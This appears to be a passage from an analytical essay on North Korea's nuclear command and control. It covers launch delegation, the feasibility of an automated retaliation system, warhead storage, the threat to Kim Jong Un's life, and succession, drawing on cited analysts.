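The South Korean army officer Myeongguk Cheon concluded that outsiders could identify who approves a nuclear launch and which forces operate the missiles, but little else about the command system (Cheon (2019), in *DPRK’S NC3 SYSTEM*). The missiles belong mainly to the Strategic Force, a separate branch of the armed forces. It is much less clear who holds the warheads.

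The 2022 exercise suggests that missile crews don't normally have warheads, because it included practice in taking them out of storage. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that North Korea keeps some at Yongdoktong, in the north-west. Smith and Bernstein expected it to keep warheads and missiles at different sites under parallel chains of command. In a crisis, Kim could order the two brought together and have the crews wait for instructions.

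Storing warheads separately from missiles would protect Kim from a disloyal missile commander in ordinary times, but it would also limit what any advance order could achieve. If a surprise attack killed Kim and cut the roads around the storage site, even officers with his written permission to retaliate would first have to reach the warheads, persuade the guards to release them and drive them to the missiles while enemy aircraft searched for such convoys.

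Kim would still benefit from delegating launch authority to forces without warheads, because his enemies can't be sure where the warheads are. The evidence on storage therefore fits conditional delegation, Arceneaux's category for North Korea, better than it fits a force that is always ready to fire.

### What a machine would need

Of the analysts, Lee Sangkyu takes the idea of machine launch most seriously. Writing for APLN, he argues that reading the 2022 clause as delegation might go too far, and that North Korea more likely has something similar to Perimeter in mind. He says such a system would depend on the country's technology and be a long-term project. In making the comparison, he assumes that Perimeter launches by itself, although most of the evidence suggests that a crew makes the final decision.

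A fully automated launch would need several things that North Korea either lacks or has not shown.

| Requirement | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Sensors that recognise an attack | Ageing air-defence radars, one radar aircraft shown in 2025, and no known missile-warning satellites |
| Links that survive the attack | Probably buried cables; no known command rockets like Perimeter's |
| Missiles that can fire without a crew | Mostly missiles on trucks; a few tests from silos or underwater launchers |
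| Warheads already fitted and unlocked | Probably in separate storage in peacetime |

The sensors are the easiest part to obtain, at least for detecting nuclear explosions. North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, so its engineers know how to measure a blast, and ordinary seismometers would detect one near Pyongyang. A conventional strike that killed Kim would be harder to identify, because a machine would have to distinguish it from an accident at an ammunition depot or an air raid that he survived.

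Radar could give only very brief warning. Suppose a missile from South Korea takes five minutes to reach Pyongyang, and radar operators need two of those minutes to detect and report it. Kim then has three minutes to decide or get away. Seo cites an estimate by Panda that American missiles would take about 17 minutes from Guam, if the United States based them there.

North Korea has made the most progress with its missiles. Many of the newer ones burn solid fuel, so they can be kept ready to launch. But North Korea has put most of them on trucks, which still need crews who could refuse to launch them.

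Kim could keep two or three missiles in silos, with warheads fitted, and connect only those to a machine. That would be within North Korea's abilities and might be enough to frighten Seoul. But it would leave some of his best weapons permanently armed in places that satellites could find. Analysts have not identified any such silos in service, and Kim has not claimed to have any. His silence is some evidence against a machine, because a machine could deter an attack only if his enemies knew about it.

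Kim called for more use of artificial intelligence in national defence at the February 2026 party congress, according to the Institute for the Study of War. This could include interpreting radar signals or guiding drones, and there is no sign that he meant letting AI make the launch decision.

### Is it only a threat?

There may be no procedure for automatic launch. Writing "automatically" into a law is easy, and Kim benefits if South Korean planners believe it. If so, one would expect vague wording and heavy publicity, with no institutions or training afterwards. The wording is vague enough to fit, and state media publicised a speech in which Kim discussed the law.

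According to Seo's summary, several South Korean scholars leaned this way when the law was new. Hwang Il-do thought North Korea had enough weapons to frighten the United States but not enough to be sure of retaliating after an American attack, so Washington might be tempted to destroy the arsenal or kill Kim. Hwang saw the automatic threat as a stopgap to discourage such an attack until the arsenal had grown. Koo Bon-yoon and Park Seong-ho called the threat to use nuclear weapons first a bluff, partly because North Korea had not built a command system to deploy and operate short-range nuclear weapons.

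Their argument is weaker now, because North Korea has since named a management system, drilled its crews and written its command organisation into the constitution. The arsenal has also grown. Seo uses an estimate of 20 to 30 warheads for 2022, while Han puts the total in July 2026 at 60 to 100 weapons. Hwang's explanation implies that North Korea would rely less on the automatic threat as the gap closed. North Korea has kept the clause, though even 100 weapons might not be enough to reassure Kim.

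None of this rules out a partial bluff. Kim could have a real command organisation and real drills, which from outside would look exactly like genuine delegation, but keep the codes himself and intend to hand them over only if he felt certain that war was coming.

Korean specialists are also divided about whether Kim Jong Un would hand over control. Kim Hong-ik, writing in 2021, expected him to refuse because delegation would be politically dangerous at home and because the army's poor intelligence might lead officers to mistake an allied exercise for an attack. Seo reads the 2022 law as conditional delegation, because a strike that goes ahead when command is in danger can't depend on a new order from Kim Jong Un. Kim Hong-ik's objections are good reasons for a ruler to be cautious, but he raised them before either legal text existed.

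### Short-range missiles and submarines

Kim's newer weapons will make it harder for him to control launches personally. In February 2026, North Korea unveiled 50 new launchers for 600 mm rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads and would be meant for use early in a war in Korea. Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University, argues that if fighting cut the front off from Pyongyang, the rockets would be unusable unless Kim had already let local commanders fire them, which would be risky for him.

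The size of the arsenal limits how far Kim could do this. Arming each new launcher with one warhead would take 50 weapons, at least half of the arsenal by Han's estimate. Han thinks North Korea can produce enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year, so replacing those 50 would take about three to seven years. Most of the launchers will therefore probably carry conventional explosives, and Kim would need to trust only a few selected units with nuclear rockets. That would resemble Smith and Bernstein's hybrid model.

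The arrangement would still be dangerous for both sides. South Korean commanders couldn't tell which launchers had nuclear rockets, so they would have reason to attack all of them early. The commander of a unit that did have them would know that they might be lost within hours. According to Seo, Narang and Panda argued in 2017 that North Korea's rudimentary command structure and the likelihood of jamming raised the risk of a fail-deadly outcome in a crisis, however centralised the system was on paper. Panda told Reuters in 2022 that he thought a fail-deadly system was unlikely for the time being. The two views are compatible if Kim keeps tight control in peacetime and loses it once fighting starts.

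Arceneaux and Feaver, also summarised by Seo, expect North Korea to delegate early in a war because its small arsenal and its command system would be among the first targets. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with central command and be unable to join a nuclear response. Being able to delegate launch authority to them would help, but the units would also need warheads, working radios and some idea of what was happening.

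The same problem is worse for submarines. In September 2023, North Korea launched the *Hero Kim Kun Ok*, which it calls a tactical nuclear attack submarine. Kim would have to send it to sea with everything its crew needed to fire, or risk that the codes never reached them. He could keep it near port, where he can watch it, but the enemy could find it more easily there. Long patrols with nuclear weapons aboard would be better evidence of delegation than anything in the constitution.

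### The threat to Kim's life

South Korea's plans give Kim a strong reason to arrange for retaliation after his death. Korean Massive Punishment and Retaliation is aimed at his leadership, and in 2017 South Korea also set up a special forces brigade to attack the North's leaders in a war. A second plan, Kill Chain, would destroy North Korean missiles before they could be fired. If Kim has not delegated launch authority, the two plans reinforce each other, because killing him early would leave fewer missiles to hunt.

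American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, less than two months before the strike that killed Ali Khamenei. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News International that Iran was "the wake-up call" for North Korea.

The assembly approved the revised constitution on 23 March, less than four weeks after Khamenei's death, which suggests a link. But 38 North thinks the published text combines rounds of amendments made over several years, so Kim may have added the power to delegate before the attack on Iran. The "automatic" clause came earlier, when the main threat he could point to was South Korea's own plans.

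It is harder to judge how much Kim fears his generals. Smith and Bernstein cite the exceptionally high turnover of senior officers, compared with that under his father and grandfather, as a sign that he doesn't trust them. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he also replaced the head of the Organization and Guidance Department, the party body that supervises officials, after only four months in the job.

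North Korea's 2023 constitution removed a phrase about defending Kim Jong Un. NK News' *Why North Korea dropped a reference to ‘defending’ Kim Jong Un* offers a more reassuring interpretation of this, as a sign that he had eliminated the military threats he perceived to his rule. One deleted phrase is weak evidence for that. If it is right, Kim might feel secure enough to delegate launch authority, but frequently dismissing officers would also give them a reason to resent him.

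The 2026 constitution also strengthens Kim Jong Un's formal position. The assembly can no longer recall him (The Korea Times, 2026), and he can dismiss its chairman and the premier between sessions. Cha and Han (2026), in *북한 新헌법의 의미*, see the document as a display of his supremacy. He may have allowed a clause about delegation because the same text removes the last legal means of replacing him.

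### Who would take over?

Kim's death would leave North Korea with no ruler and no commander of its nuclear forces. The assembly elects the head of the State Affairs Commission, so that post would legally be vacant until the assembly met, and a nuclear war would be over or lost long before then.

Kim could name a successor, but Smith and Bernstein warn that an heir might become a rival centre of power. Kim knows that danger well. He had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013. In 2017 his half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, died in a nerve-agent attack in Malaysia, which South Korea and the United States blamed on North Korea.

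Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, is a safer choice. She first appeared in public at a long-range missile test in November 2022, two months after the nuclear law, and South Korean intelligence has since described her as his most likely successor. Seo suspects that the law and the succession are connected. The only evidence is the timing, but presenting her beside a missile associates the weapons with the family rather than the army.

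Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, can't yet solve the problem of who would launch if he were killed. She is thought to be in her early teens, so an adult would have to command in her name and could become the real ruler. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, has the experience and the family name, but she might then be reluctant to give up power to her niece. State media also often show Kim Ju Ae beside her father at weapons tests, where a single missile could kill them both.

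An appointed committee avoids some of these dangers. None of its members would have a claim to rule by birth, and Kim can replace them whenever he likes or give them authority only for the length of a crisis. But they would have to agree on what had happened to him. In April 2020, he disappeared from public view for about three weeks, and foreign news organisations reported that he was gravely ill or dead before he reappeared at a fertiliser factory. His own officials presumably knew the truth, but they might not in a war, with the capital under attack and the telephones down.
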